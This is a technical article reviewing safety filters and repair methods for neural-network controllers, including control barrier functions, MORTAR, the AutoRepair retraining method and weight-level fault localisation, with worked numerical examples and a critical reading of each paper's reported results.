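The simplest filter uses a hand-written candidate barrier function. Let d be the gap, v the speed, a the braking rate and u the acceleration, which is negative when the car brakes.

1. The candidate is h = d − v²/(2a).
2. The gap shrinks at rate v and the speed changes at rate u, so the rate of change of h is −v − vu/a.
3. The filter requires this rate plus h to be at least zero. Solving for u gives u ≤ −a(1 − h/v).

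If the network's proposed acceleration meets this limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise, the filter replaces it with the limit, which is the smallest possible correction. With d = 30 metres, v = 20 m/s and a = 8 m/s², h is 5 metres and the limit is −8 × (1 − 5/20) = −6 m/s², so the filter changes the network's proposed acceleration of 0 to −6 m/s².

If the network keeps proposing to hold the speed, the filter keeps braking. After three seconds the car is about 25 centimetres from the wall and still moving towards it at about 0.3 m/s. The limit never requires more than 8 m/s² of braking while h is at least zero, so a car that can brake at 8 m/s² can always follow the filter. The candidate is therefore a valid barrier function for that car.

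A candidate barrier function that uses only distance would not work, because it ignores speed. Kim simulated a robot with a maximum acceleration of 5 m/s² among ten obstacles. With a filter that only kept the robot's predicted position two steps (0.02 seconds) ahead clear of obstacles, the robot collided in 87 to 93 per cent of runs. A robot that could stop instantly had no collisions with the same kind of filter. Kim therefore warns that experiments with such idealised robots, which are common in this field, provide little evidence about machines with momentum.

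### When the brakes are weaker than the formula assumes

On a wet road where the brakes can provide only 6 m/s² of deceleration, the car needs 33.3 metres to stop and cannot avoid the wall, but the filter still computes h = 5. It requests 6 m/s² of braking, the maximum available, and a moment later it requests more.

The computed h stays positive for 1.2 seconds, until the car is 10 metres from the wall and moving at 12.6 m/s. About a second later the car hits the wall at 6.3 m/s. With the correct braking rate, h would have been negative from the start, at −3.3 metres.

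Adding the weaker braking limit to the filter does not help if the candidate barrier function stays the same. The filter must then find an acceleration that is no lower than −6 m/s² and also meets the barrier condition. Just after the start, no such acceleration exists, so the filter's problem is infeasible. A filter with no fallback then has no action to output, and the safety argument no longer holds.

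Infeasibility is not a reliable warning either. With a gain α, the condition requires the rate of change of h plus αh to be at least zero. A larger gain lets the robot approach an obstacle faster and brake later. In Kim's simulations, gains of 1 and 2 produced no collisions. With a gain of 5 and a top speed of 3 m/s, the robot collided in 82 per cent of runs, but the filter became infeasible in only 2 per cent.

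### A learned barrier on a race track

Nobody has a simple formula like the stopping distance for a car that must steer between obstacles at the limit of its grip. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues, 2026) learns the barrier from simulated emergencies. One network learns to predict the motion of a simulated 1:10-scale race car. The method uses this network to simulate 22 emergency manoeuvres from each sampled state, such as braking hard while steering left. The state counts as safe if at least one manoeuvre avoids a collision. A second network, the barrier, learns to predict the clearance that the best manoeuvre achieves.

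A barrier trained only on an obstacle's shape would label as safe even those states outside the obstacle from which no manoeuvre could avoid it. Such states made up 0.3 per cent of all states outside the obstacle at speeds below 1 m/s, and 4.4 per cent at speeds above 4 m/s.

Nobody proved that the barrier satisfies its conditions. Vamsi and colleagues tested it on held-out states, and 1.7 per cent of the unsafe states near obstacles received a positive score. They therefore raised the threshold from 0 to 0.2, and no unsafe test state passed.

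The filter must stay within the motor and steering limits but may violate the barrier condition at a penalty. The optimisation therefore always has a solution, although that solution may be unsafe.

They tested the filter on 200 new track layouts with two controllers. One was a conventional planner that simulates 50 random variations of its plan at each step and favours the better ones. The other was a neural network that had learned to imitate such a planner on an empty track. A run counts as unsafe if the car hits something or leaves the track. These are the results at 4 m/s:

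| Controller | Reached the goal | Unsafe | Stalled | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 168 | 12 | 20 | 0 |
| Planner with learned barrier | 169 | 0 | 31 | 0 |
| Neural network with learned barrier | 155 | 1 | 44 | 0 |
| Planner with hand-written barrier | 55 | 70 | 18 | 57 |

The learned barrier eliminated the planner's accidents in this test, but zero in 200 is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with an accident rate of up to 1.5 per cent. The filtered neural network had three accidents at 3.5 m/s. This result is harder to interpret because Vamsi and colleagues did not report a test of the network without the filter.

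The hand-written barrier gave much worse results than no filter. Its formula came from a simplified car model that ignores tyre sliding and delays in the motor and steering.

On the 12 layouts where the planner alone had an accident, the filter changed the action in 44 per cent of steps. The filtered car finished 8 of these layouts and about 161 of the other 188. The planner alone finished 168 of those 188, so the filter probably stopped some cars that would have finished safely.

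Each correction took 7.2 to 7.9 milliseconds on one processor core, well within the 20-millisecond control interval and much faster than Zhou and colleagues' search for a safe continuation.

Vamsi and colleagues also reduced the track's friction by 30 per cent without retraining anything. On 16 layouts, the planner alone was unsafe in seven runs and the filtered planner in one. At 6 m/s, however, the front tyres reach the limit of their grip. The effect of steering in the barrier condition then changes sign, and the filter steers the car into the wall.

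### Why engineers use unproved filters

An unproved filter can be added to almost any controller and takes far less work than a proof. Even an imperfect filter can prevent many accidents. Kim tested a learned controller that steers a robot through a crowd of 20 moving obstacles. A hand-written filter reduced collisions from 19.4 to 10.8 per cent of runs and raised the success rate from 80.6 to 89.2 per cent. Adding the barrier condition to the training reward instead reduced collisions only to 15.6 per cent.

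Safety filters also help vision-language-action models that control robot arms. In *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026), the arm collided in 66 per cent of episodes without a filter. OSCBF, a filter that uses barrier functions, reduced this to 49 per cent in one comparison, and the paper's own filter reduced it to 27 per cent. Task completion fell from 63 per cent without a filter to 61 per cent with the paper's filter.

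A barrier can also be wrong in part of the state space and still hold in the states the system visits. Henzinger and colleagues examined a learned satellite barrier that had failed full verification. A check of the states reachable within the next 4 seconds found no fault in 318 of 323 simulated runs. When the check covered 20 seconds, the number fell to 142.

### False confidence

A barrier function can pass checks on nearly all sampled states and still have a dangerous fault. In *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure*, Bhave and Khound (2026) trained a barrier for a simulated quadcopter with a conventional controller. Away from hovering, the barrier met its condition in at least 99.9 per cent of the sampled states near the boundary of the safe region. With only the barrier filter, the quadcopter collided in 5 of 576 runs.

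The barrier condition alone is not enough, partly because it assumes continuous control, while the quadcopter holds each action for 0.05 seconds. Bhave and Khound therefore added a program that simulates the chosen action and brakes if no tested action is acceptable. None of the 576 runs with this addition ended in a collision. The simulation check alone was not enough either. Without the barrier condition, 10 of 288 runs with a longer check ended in a collision, as did 23 with a one-step check.

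In these runs, which all started from rest, a carefully tuned hand-written barrier with the longer check also prevented all collisions, and the quadcopter reached its goal more often than with the learned barrier. The learned barrier's advantage was that it accepted more fast approaches as safe, 48 compared with 27, and none of them ended in a collision.

A barrier that passes every test can also become wrong later, when tyres wear or a robot picks up a heavier load. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* describes a statistical test for this. It uses the reverse sign convention, so the barrier value B must not rise on average. The monitor starts a score at 1 and multiplies it at every step by 1 + λδ, where δ is the latest change in B and λ is a sensitivity that the monitor sets before measuring that change.

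If the barrier condition holds, the probability that the score ever reaches 20 during a run is at most 5 per cent. With λ = 10, eight successive rises of 0.05 bring the score to 25.6 and trigger an alarm. For a vision-language-action model, evaluating the barrier and updating the score took 0.43 milliseconds per step.

Such an alarm means the barrier no longer fits the system's behaviour, but it may come too late to prevent an accident. On the wet road, h starts to fall faster than the condition allows almost as soon as the car brakes. A monitor could detect this within a few tenths of a second, but the car was already unable to stop in time when it began braking.

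## Correcting single actions with a learned safety predictor: MORTAR

*MORTAR* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trains a small neural network on complete runs to predict how well a run will end if the controller takes its proposed action. If the prediction is bad, a short search changes the action to improve the prediction. The method uses only the controller's input state and output action, so both the controller and the plant can be black boxes. A barrier filter instead relies on a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, which someone must write or train, usually with some knowledge of how the plant moves.

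### Learning the score from noisy runs

A well-trained controller rarely fails, so its runs contain few failures to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore add random noise to its actions. When a robot arm had to reach for a point, the noise cut one controller's success rate from 99 to 59 per cent. They recorded 5,000 runs of 300 steps for each combination of task and controller. At 60 steps per second, a rate they call typical, each combination takes about seven hours of motion with thousands of failures, so in practice the method needs a simulator.

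Each run gets a robustness score, which is positive if the run met its requirement. Wang and colleagues label all 300 state-action pairs in the run with this score. The network M learns to predict the score from a single pair, and its prediction approaches the average final score of the noisy runs that passed through similar pairs.

The predicted sign was correct for 83 to 94 per cent of test pairs. The paper does not say whether all the pairs from a run went into the same data split. If they did not, the test was too easy, because neighbouring pairs have almost the same state and exactly the same label.

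A predictor that is accurate on noisy runs can still raise many false alarms in normal use. In the reaching task, the predictor for the same controller was right for 92 per cent of pairs, but the controller fails in only 1 per cent of normal runs. If the predictor errs equally often on good and bad runs, with or without noise, about nine in ten alarms in normal use would be false. This matters less than it would for a monitor that stops the robot, because a false alarm here only alters an action slightly.

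### From an alarm to a corrected action

An alarm occurs when M(s, a), the predicted score for state s and action a, is below a threshold ψ_min. Wang and colleagues set this threshold to zero. The repair is a change p to the action that minimises

(M(s, a + p) − ψ_max)²

under two conditions:

- The new prediction M(s, a + p) lies between ψ_min and ψ_max.
- The new action a + p lies within two standard deviations of the average recorded action, and never outside the recorded range.

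The cap ψ_max is the average score in the training data plus two standard deviations. Wang and colleagues introduce it because the safest action may be so cautious that the robot neglects its task. That reason does not apply to their tests, in which the safety requirement is to complete the task.

The cap can also be too high to have any effect. In the reaching task, the score is 24 centimetres minus the arm's smallest distance from the target, so it cannot exceed 24. If half the runs scored +20 and half −20, the average would be 0 and the standard deviation 20, which would put the cap at 40.

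Solving this problem exactly would take too long, so Wang and colleagues use the Basic Iterative Method. Researchers devised it to attack image classifiers by changing a picture slightly until the classifier gives a wrong answer. In its usual form, each step uses the network's gradient to move every component of the input by a fixed amount in the direction that brings the output closer to a target. MORTAR takes at most three steps of size 0.1 and stops as soon as the prediction lies between the threshold and the cap. It then multiplies the total change by a factor α, to avoid jerky motion, and clips the result to the permitted range.

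Suppose the action is a single number and the controller proposes 0.2, for which M predicts −0.05. If each search step adds 0.1 to the action and 0.04 to the prediction, the search stops after two steps, at an action of 0.4 with a prediction of +0.03. But with α = 0.5, the arm receives only half the change, an action of 0.3, for which the prediction is −0.01, still below the threshold. The published algorithm does not check the prediction again after scaling and clipping, so the final action may not meet the condition the search was meant to satisfy.

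### The baseline: a linear safety layer

The method that Wang and colleagues use for comparison comes from research on robots that learn by trial and error. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, predict how an action will change a measured quantity c, such as a robot's position, one step ahead. Their model is linear in the action:

c(next state) ≈ c(s) + g(s)·a

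A small network computes the coefficients g from the state. If the proposed action a would push c above its limit C, the smallest sufficient correction is to subtract λg from a, where λ = (c + g·a − C)/(g·g).

Suppose a ball is at position 0.85 and must not go past 0.9. The controller proposes a velocity of 1, and g is 0.1, so the predicted position is 0.95. Then λ = 0.05/0.01 = 5, and the layer reduces the velocity by 0.5, which brings the ball to the limit. In four simulated tasks, the layer prevented every violation, even while the controller was learning.

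Dalal and colleagues had first tried gradient descent on a full neural predictor, the approach that MORTAR later took. It found safe actions, but it was slow, could get stuck in a local minimum, and was unstable because the prediction was much more sensitive to some components of the action than to others. MORTAR takes only a few steps of fixed size, which avoids the long computation and the uneven sensitivity, but its search can still get stuck.

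### Five tasks for one robot arm

The five systems in the evaluation are one simulated robot arm with five tasks. Wang and colleagues trained two controllers for each task, ten in all, with the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and TRPO. The eight specifications are a standard requirement for each task and a stricter one for three of them. For example, the arm's finger must come within 24 centimetres of the target, or within 6 centimetres under the stricter requirement. Each of the "over 300" runs is apparently a batch of many attempts, since 16 combinations of controller and specification, seven methods and three random seeds multiply to 336.

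None of the requirements forbids a collision or anything else dangerous, so the success rate is the only measure of both safety and task completion. The table shows success rates in per cent, in the order no repair / safety layer / MORTAR.

| Task | PPO, standard | PPO, strict | TRPO, standard | TRPO, strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 99 / 97 / 100 | 66 / 60 / 69 | 100 / 100 / 100 | 71 / 21 / 73 |
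| Stack cubes | 100 / 100 / 100 | 86 / 83 / 92 | 100 / 99 / 100 | 80 / 86 / 83 |
| Put a peg in a hole | 82 / 74 / 86 | – | 92 / 94 / 98 | – |
| Balance a ball on a tray | 98 / 98 / 99 | 21 / 20 / 29 | 100 / 99 / 93 | 99 / 100 / 99 |
| Catch a ball | 100 / 70 / 100 | – | 97 / 60 / 99 | – |

MORTAR raised the success rate in 10 of the 16 combinations, by at most 8 percentage points. It made no difference in five, where the controller already succeeded in at least 99 per cent of attempts. In the last, ball balancing with TRPO, the reported rate fell from 100 to 93 per cent. The 93 is probably a misprint, because a ball that meets the strict requirement also meets the standard one, so the standard rate should not be below the strict rate of 99 per cent. Another table in the paper also lists 100 per cent for the same test.

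The safety layer lowered the success rate in 10 combinations, once by 50 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that a linear model cannot describe such complicated motion. The layer is also poorly suited to these tasks because Dalal and colleagues designed it for quantities that must stay within a limit at every step, whereas an arm that has to reach a target within five seconds may start far from it.

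MORTAR might have done better under the strict requirements with a higher threshold, because its predictors learned only the standard scores. With the threshold at zero, an alarm in the reaching task means that the finger will probably miss the target by more than 24 centimetres. A run meets the strict 6-centimetre requirement only if its standard score is at least 18 centimetres, so the threshold should have been 18 centimetres to match that requirement.

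A short local search also works poorly when the proposed action is far from a good one. *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) tested correcting actions with up to 20 gradient steps to reduce a learned estimate of future violations. A simulated four-legged robot trained without regard to a speed limit broke it in 95 per cent of steps, and correcting its actions reduced this to 39 per cent. When training also penalised violations, correction reduced the figure to 0.6 per cent. MORTAR does not change the controller's network, so its search has to start from whatever action the controller proposes.

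Chance could explain much of MORTAR's improvement. If each rate came from 100 attempts, the largest gain, from 21 to 29 per cent, would have a standard error of 6 points. In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, an unchanged robot policy's success rates differed by up to 14.5 points across eleven rounds on the same scenes. That policy picks its actions partly at random, so its results may vary more than those of Wang and colleagues. The learned corrector in the eleven-round study had a detectable benefit on only one of four tasks, and a scripted return to an earlier arm position worked about as well on that task.

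The evidence on speed is clearer. With the PPO controllers, a step took 8.8 milliseconds on average with MORTAR and 7.5 without, and MORTAR added less than 2 milliseconds in every task. Running at 60 steps per second allows 16.7 milliseconds per step. Two conventional search methods, Nelder-Mead and COBYLA, took 28 and 18 milliseconds when allowed 100 iterations.

### Blaming early actions for a late failure

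Suppose a car drives towards a wall from 60 metres away at 20 m/s and never brakes. It hits the wall after 3 seconds, but for the first 1.75 seconds it could still have stopped in time. More than half of its recorded actions were harmless, but MORTAR would label all of them with the crash score. Other runs begin the same way and end well, so the network learns an average of good and bad scores for these early actions.

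This average is a fair forecast for the noisy controller but too pessimistic for the controller without noise, which fails in 1 per cent of runs in the reaching task, compared with 41 per cent with noise. The forecast also leaves out corrections to later actions, which MORTAR may make at every step.

One alternative is temporal-difference learning, which trains each prediction to agree with the prediction for the next step. In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared failure detectors that had the same inputs and network design but different training targets. On tasks absent from training, temporal-difference targets gave better early warnings than whole-run labels in five of eight comparisons and worse ones in three. Huang and colleagues' own detector, which uses whole-run labels, ranked first on unseen tasks in all four settings.

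Labeling the exact moment of failure helps only if enough runs are labeled. For *FailureSpot*, people marked when each failure began. On new tasks with the π₀ robot model, a detector trained on whole-run labels scored 76.6 for picking out the failing moments, where 50 is guessing. The same kind of network trained on exact labels for a small share of the runs scored 61.8. It reached 90.5 when it was pretrained on rough warning signs, such as frozen or erratic motion, and then trained on exact labels for the runs where its predictions were least certain. With another model, OpenVLA, this combination scored slightly below training on whole-run labels.

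Whole-run labels are a more serious problem for correction than for detection. A detector can do well by recognising states that usually end badly, even if it ignores the proposed action. A correction depends on how the prediction differs between actions in the same state. One action out of 300 usually has little effect on the final score, so the network may learn very little about these differences. The accuracy figures of Wang and colleagues do not measure how well it learned them.

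In *Guided Action Flow*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) did test whether the direction of their corrections mattered. They used temporal-difference learning on 40 runs per task to train a critic, a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to success. The critic's gradient steers a robot policy as the policy generates each action. On six real tasks, this raised the success rate from 60 to 82.5 per cent. In three of these tasks, they replaced the gradient with a random direction of the same size. The learned direction raised the success rate by 25 percentage points, while the random one lowered it by 13. Unlike MORTAR, this method needs access to the policy's internal sampling process.

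### Actions that only fool the predictor

MORTAR searches for safer actions with a method designed to find a network's mistakes, so when the predicted safety improves, the new action may be safer or the predictor may just be overrating it. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) describes the same problem in design work, where gradient search tends to find inputs that a learned model scores too highly. It proposes running the search during training and teaching the model to give such inputs lower scores, although this can make the model underrate ordinary inputs too.

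*Shape Your Body* (2026) uses a learned value function to improve the bodies of simulated robots. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting design, the robots' actual performance collapsed after 10 to 20 search steps while the predicted value kept rising. With the penalty, actual performance and predicted value rose together.

Longer searches had mixed effects in MORTAR's own tests. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit for Nelder-Mead and COBYLA from 3 to 100 iterations, the success rate rose in 13 of 32 comparisons, fell in 8 and stayed the same in 11. In the peg task with PPO, the controller succeeded in 82 per cent of attempts without repair, 74 per cent with 3 iterations of Nelder-Mead and 68 per cent with 100. If the predictor ranks actions correctly, a longer search should not make the arm perform worse. The search may have exploited errors in the predictor, but the fall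 may also be due to chance.

Several of MORTAR's design choices limit the danger. The search takes at most three small steps, stops at the first acceptable prediction and does not aim above the cap. Keeping actions within two standard deviations of the average rules out commands unlike anything in the data. However, these limits apply only to the action, not to its combination with the state. Closing the gripper passes the test both near a cube, where it is an ordinary action, and half a metre away, where it is useless.

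Calibrating the predictor on recorded runs would not close this gap, because the resulting error margin would cover only actions that the controller itself proposes. The search selects actions with high predicted safety, so it is more likely to pick ones whose safety the predictor overestimates.

### Later safeguards against a wrong predictor

Some newer methods keep the gradient search but make the predictor less likely to underestimate risk. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a study of self-driving cars, trains two networks to estimate the risk of an action and uses the higher estimate. A bad action passes only if both networks underestimate its risk, which is less likely than one network doing so unless both make the same errors.

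Other methods measure how reliable the model is in the current situation. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) study robots that predict future camera observations in compressed form. Their filter treats high uncertainty in these predictions as a hazard and steers the robot away from it. *When World Models Lie* (2026) compares each prediction with what the robot then observes. It calculates the range of errors to expect and uses the lowest safety value within that range, so the filter becomes more conservative when recent predictions have been inaccurate.

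*ADReFT* (2025) trains a network to output the corrected decision directly, so it needs no search during driving. It then improves the network by reinforcement learning, with a reward that favours small changes when the surroundings are safe. This training uses the outcomes of the network's own corrections, so a correction that looks good but turns out badly can earn a poor reward. MORTAR's predictor doesn't learn from the outcomes of its repairs, because Wang and colleagues train it before the first repair.

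## Repairing failed runs and retraining on them: AutoRepair

*AUTOREPAIR* (Lyu, Song and colleagues, 2023) takes the recording of a whole failed run and uses a simulator to search for actions that would have kept the run safe. It then retrains the network on the corrected run, whereas MORTAR corrects one action at a time and leaves the network unchanged.

The method does not need the plant's equations, only a simulator it can run. Retraining requires access to the network. The method also assumes that the controller's decisions caused the violation, so it cannot find a correction if, for example, a lead car brakes so hard that nothing could prevent a collision.

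### Patching one run

Suppose a car with cruise control travels at 20 m/s behind a truck that keeps a steady 10 m/s. The gap is 42 metres at the start and must stay above 5 metres. The network does nothing for 3 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s². The gap drops below 5 metres at 3.9 seconds, shrinks to 2 metres at 5 seconds and is back above 5 metres at 6.1 seconds. The robustness score of the run is −3 metres.

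AutoRepair repairs such a run in four steps:

1. It finds the stretch of the run that violates the requirement, here from 3.9 to 6.1 seconds.
2. It searches for a patch, a short sequence of replacement actions. The patch must start no later than 3.9 seconds and end no later than 6.1 seconds.
3. It reruns the simulation with the same behaviour of the truck. The network drives until the patch starts and again after the patch ends.
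4. If the new run still contains a violation, it repeats the first three steps. Once the run is safe, it adds the states and actions to the training data.

The patch has time limits because an action cannot change the past. A patch that starts after 3.9 seconds leaves the start of the violation in place, and one that continues after 6.1 seconds changes actions that didn't contribute to it. These limits narrow the search but don't identify when the mistake occurred. Starting the patch at 3.9 seconds is too late because the car is still closing in at about 5.5 m/s. If the car brakes at 5 m/s², it must start before 2.7 seconds.

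The repetition is necessary because the patch puts the network in a new situation. If the car brakes from 2.6 to 4.6 seconds, the network takes over again 6 metres behind the truck at the same speed. It may then accelerate towards the speed the driver has set and cause a second violation. (As printed, the algorithm returns control to the original network for everything before the newest patch, which would undo the earlier ones. The program presumably keeps them.)

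### Safety against small changes

A patch has two competing objectives. It should make the robustness score up to the end of the violation as high as possible, and it should change the original actions as little as possible. Lyu and colleagues want small changes to protect the controller's other qualities, such as speed, and to keep extreme actions out of the training data. For the car behind the truck, the options include these:

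| Braking at 5 m/s² starts at | Change from the network's timing | Smallest gap | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 s | 0.2 s earlier | 4 m | −1 |
| 2.6 s | 0.4 s earlier | 6 m | +1 |
| 2.0 s | 1 s earlier | 12 m | +7 |
| 1.0 s | 2 s earlier | 22 m | +17 |

The options in the table form a Pareto front, meaning that none is better than another on both objectives. AutoRepair searches for such a front with NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm. Each candidate patch consists of six numbers: a start time, an end time and four action values. The program joins the action values with straight lines. The algorithm simulates 40 candidates, favours those that no other candidate beats on every objective, and combines and randomly alters them to produce the next generation. It stops after 10 generations.

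A rule then has to pick one safe patch from the front. Lyu and colleagues compare three:

- MinSat, the default, picks the patch with the lowest score that still meets the requirement.
- Similar picks the safe patch that changes the original actions least.
- Random picks any safe patch.

In the table, MinSat and Similar would both pick braking at 2.6 seconds. They can disagree in practice because the program measures change in two ways, by size and by duration. A long, gentle patch can therefore count as a smaller change than a short, sharp one and also be safer.

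### Six controllers before and after

Lyu and colleagues tested AutoRepair on three simulated plants, each with two neural network controllers of different sizes:

- The cruise controller must keep a safe distance from the car ahead and stay below 30 m/s for 50 seconds. (The text defines the safe distance as 10 metres plus the braking distance, but the printed formula leaves out the braking distance.)
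- The fuel controller, for an engine model released by Toyota, must keep the ratio of air to fuel within 15 per cent of its target for 30 seconds.
- The water tank controller must bring the water level close to a target, which the requirement checks during three one-second periods.

For each controller, AutoRepair simulated 10,000 random runs, repaired the unsafe ones and retrained the network. The original and retrained networks then ran on the same 1,000 new test inputs. The table shows the percentage of these runs that were safe.

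| Controller | Original | MinSat | Similar | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control 1 | 97.4 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 97.1 |
| Cruise control 2 | 84.1 | 96.7 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Fuel control 1 | 85.4 | 83.7 | 96.3 | 99.6 |
| Fuel control 2 | 85.5 | 91.9 | 81.5 | 90.3 |
| Water tank 1 | 84.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 | 92.5 |
| Water tank 2 | 97.7 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.1 |

The best result came with Random, which cut the first fuel controller's unsafe runs from 146 in 1,000 to 4. The worst came with MinSat, which raised the first cruise controller's unsafe runs from 26 to 240. Each rule made two of the six controllers less safe. Averaged over all six, MinSat lowered the safety rate by 0.4 percentage points, while Similar raised it by 1.2 and Random by 2.6, so the default rule did worse than a random choice.

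Lyu and colleagues report gains of 0.4 to 14.2 points, but these are the gains from the best rule for each controller. An engineer could have chosen the same rules without the test runs, because in all six cases the rule with the highest safety rate on the 10,000 retraining runs was also the best on the test runs. Choosing this way gives an average gain of 7.1 points. The engineer would have to repair and retrain up to three times and treat each new network as a candidate, since it may be worse than the old one.

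### Why safe runs can produce a less safe controller

The first cruise controller became much worse after retraining, even though every repaired run in the training data is safe. Overfitting, where a network does well on its training data and badly elsewhere, does not explain this, because with MinSat the controller was safe in only 75.6 per cent of the runs used for retraining. Among these runs, the number of unsafe ones rose from 318 to about 2,440, so at least 2,100 runs that had been safe became unsafe.

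One possible cause is conflicting targets. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind another and closing in at 10 m/s. In a repaired run, the patch brakes at 4 m/s² in this state. In two other runs, the network held its speed here and stayed safe because the lead car soon accelerated. Training that minimises squared error pulls the network towards the average of the three, about 1.3 m/s². If the lead car holds its speed, braking at that rate would close 37.5 metres before the speeds match, which is more than the gap. The search makes such conflicts more likely because it tests each patch against what the lead car did next, which the network can't observe when it has to act.

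MinSat's patches also only just meet the requirement, so a network that copies them with small errors may not meet it. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because MinSat was the best rule for the second cruise controller.

Another cause is forgetting, where training on new examples spoils behaviour that was correct. In *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025) give the example of a care robot that reaches its patient except when it starts in the kitchen. After a repair, it succeeds from the kitchen but drives dangerously in the patient's bedroom. They add that keeping the weight changes small does not reliably prevent this.

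The retrained network also reaches states that are missing from the repaired runs, which contain only the states the old network reached with the help of a patch. If the new network brakes a little later than the patch did, the car ends up closer to the lead car than in any repaired run, and the training data don't show how to act there. The naive repair of Zhou and colleagues, which retrains a network on its backup's interventions, handles this by letting the new network drive and collecting further corrections, whereas the AutoRepair experiments retrained only once.

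Lyu and colleagues attribute the regressions to several factors, including the quality of the retraining, and suggest tuning the retraining settings or trying another rule. They did not test which factors were responsible. They also give only one result for each rule and controller, so some of the differences may be due to chance in the retraining. Retraining several times on the same repaired runs would show how much.

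### Four more safe runs in a thousand

The smallest reported gain is for the second water tank controller, which went from 977 safe test runs out of 1,000 to 981. This gain of 0.4 percentage points is smaller than the standard error of a safety rate near 98 per cent measured on 1,000 runs, which is about 0.5 points.

The comparison is more precise than that suggests, because both networks ran on the same test inputs and only the runs whose outcome changed matter. The published totals don't show how many changed. In the best case, the new network repaired four runs and broke none. If repairs and breakages were equally likely, four changed runs would all go the same way one time in eight. The totals also fit a case in which the network repaired 14 runs and broke 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

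The 10,000 retraining runs are more informative. Safe runs rose from 9,808 to about 9,850. Even if the network repaired all 192 old failures and caused about 150 new ones, the difference would still be about two standard errors. The improvement is therefore probably real, at least on the runs used for retraining, but very small. The same caution applies to three of the six falls in the table (0.3, 1.7 and 2.2 points), although the retraining runs also show a fall in each case.

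### Hundreds of simulations for each repair

Repairing one unsafe run took between 3 and 11 minutes on average, depending on the controller, which is 160 to 280 times as long as simulating the run once. The second cruise controller had 1,800 unsafe runs out of 10,000, and repairing them would have taken one machine nearly 12 days. The whole evaluation took about 480 hours on 20 cloud machines. A controller with fewer failures takes less time to repair but provides fewer examples to learn from.

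Lyu and colleagues also checked whether the repaired controllers had become worse in other ways, using MinSat. For cruise control, they measured distance travelled, deviation from the intended speed, and comfort, defined by how abruptly the acceleration changes. They found little loss overall. The second cruise controller became much safer while travelling almost as far and as fast as before. The second fuel controller also became safer, but its average error in the air-to-fuel ratio increased. Some of the reported improvements are in "steadiness", which is the share of time during which the safety requirement holds, so they are not independent evidence.

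AutoRepair needs a simulator that can replay the failure. To replay a real incident, engineers would need the starting state, the road conditions and the recorded motion of the other car. The simulator must first reproduce the violation with the original network, or the search has nothing to correct. Replaying the other car's recorded motion is reasonable only if its driver was not reacting to the car behind. Errors in the simulated plant matter most for patches chosen by MinSat, because those patches leave almost no margin.

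### Changing a few weights instead of all of them

Some of the same researchers later avoided retraining. In *Search-Based Repair of DNN Controllers of AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that retraining may be unable to correct failures without causing new ones, because it changes every weight. Their method, ContrRep, searches for better values for a short list of suspicious weights. It scores each candidate network by the share of 100 simulated tests that it passes. It needs no repaired runs and no judgment about which individual actions were wrong.

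The researchers tested ContrRep on four cruise and fuel controllers that had passed all 100 tests. They replaced ten weights in each with random values, after which the networks passed between 20 and 52 tests. They then gave ContrRep the ten damaged weights, in some trials along with two or four undamaged ones. After the search, the networks passed between 44 and 92 tests on average.

The search never repaired everything, and one reason may be that each weight could only move between half and double its damaged value, so it could never change sign. If the damage had turned a positive weight negative, the search could not restore its original value.

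ContrRep broke less than 1 per cent of the passing tests for cruise control but still broke up to 36 per cent for fuel control. In one trial it repaired about 21 of 65 failing tests and broke about 12 of the 35 passing ones. The scoring allows this because a repaired test offsets a broken one. The final scores also come from the same 100 tests that guided the search, so they do not show how the networks would perform on other runs. AutoRepair's separate test set gives better evidence of that.

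The search also takes many simulations, 250,000 with ten weights. A faster version starts with the failing tests that came closest to passing and skips the rest as soon as one of them still fails. It ran 43 to 84 per cent fewer simulations but usually repaired less.

### Finding the weights responsible

In practice, the engineer doesn't know which weights are damaged. Fault localisation tries to identify them. In software testing, where the technique comes from, it looks for lines of code that run often in failing tests and rarely in passing ones. This is harder with a controller, because every weight takes part in every decision, and a violation usually follows from many decisions, none of which is clearly wrong on its own.

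Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SpectAcle*, deal with this by calculating how strongly each weight influences the action at each moment. The most influential weights in each layer count as active. In a failing run, only the moments before the violation count. One of their suspicion scores is

a_f / (a_f + i_f + a_p)

where a_f and i_f are the numbers of moments in failing runs when the weight was active and inactive, and a_p is the number of moments in passing runs when it was active. In their example, a safe run has four moments and a failing run has three before its violation, each of which counts as 4/3 so that both runs carry equal weight. A weight that is active at one moment of the safe run and all three of the failing run scores 4/(4 + 0 + 1) = 0.8. Another weight, active only in the safe run, scores 0.

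The method found most of the faults that the researchers had planted in 6,067 damaged controllers. But the score measures association. A weight that correctly triggers emergency braking will often be active just before a violation, so the method may wrongly identify it as faulty.

A related method scores neurons instead, using eight patterns of activity over time, such as a neuron that stays active or one whose output rises quickly. In *Fault localization of AI-enabled cyber–physical systems by exploiting temporal neuron activation*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) then applied a search-based repair to the neurons this method identified. After repair, all 18 controllers passed all their tests, up from between 12 and 89 per cent. Six of the controllers had real faults rather than planted ones. This result is much better than ContrRep's, although the tests were apparently again those that guided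 the search.

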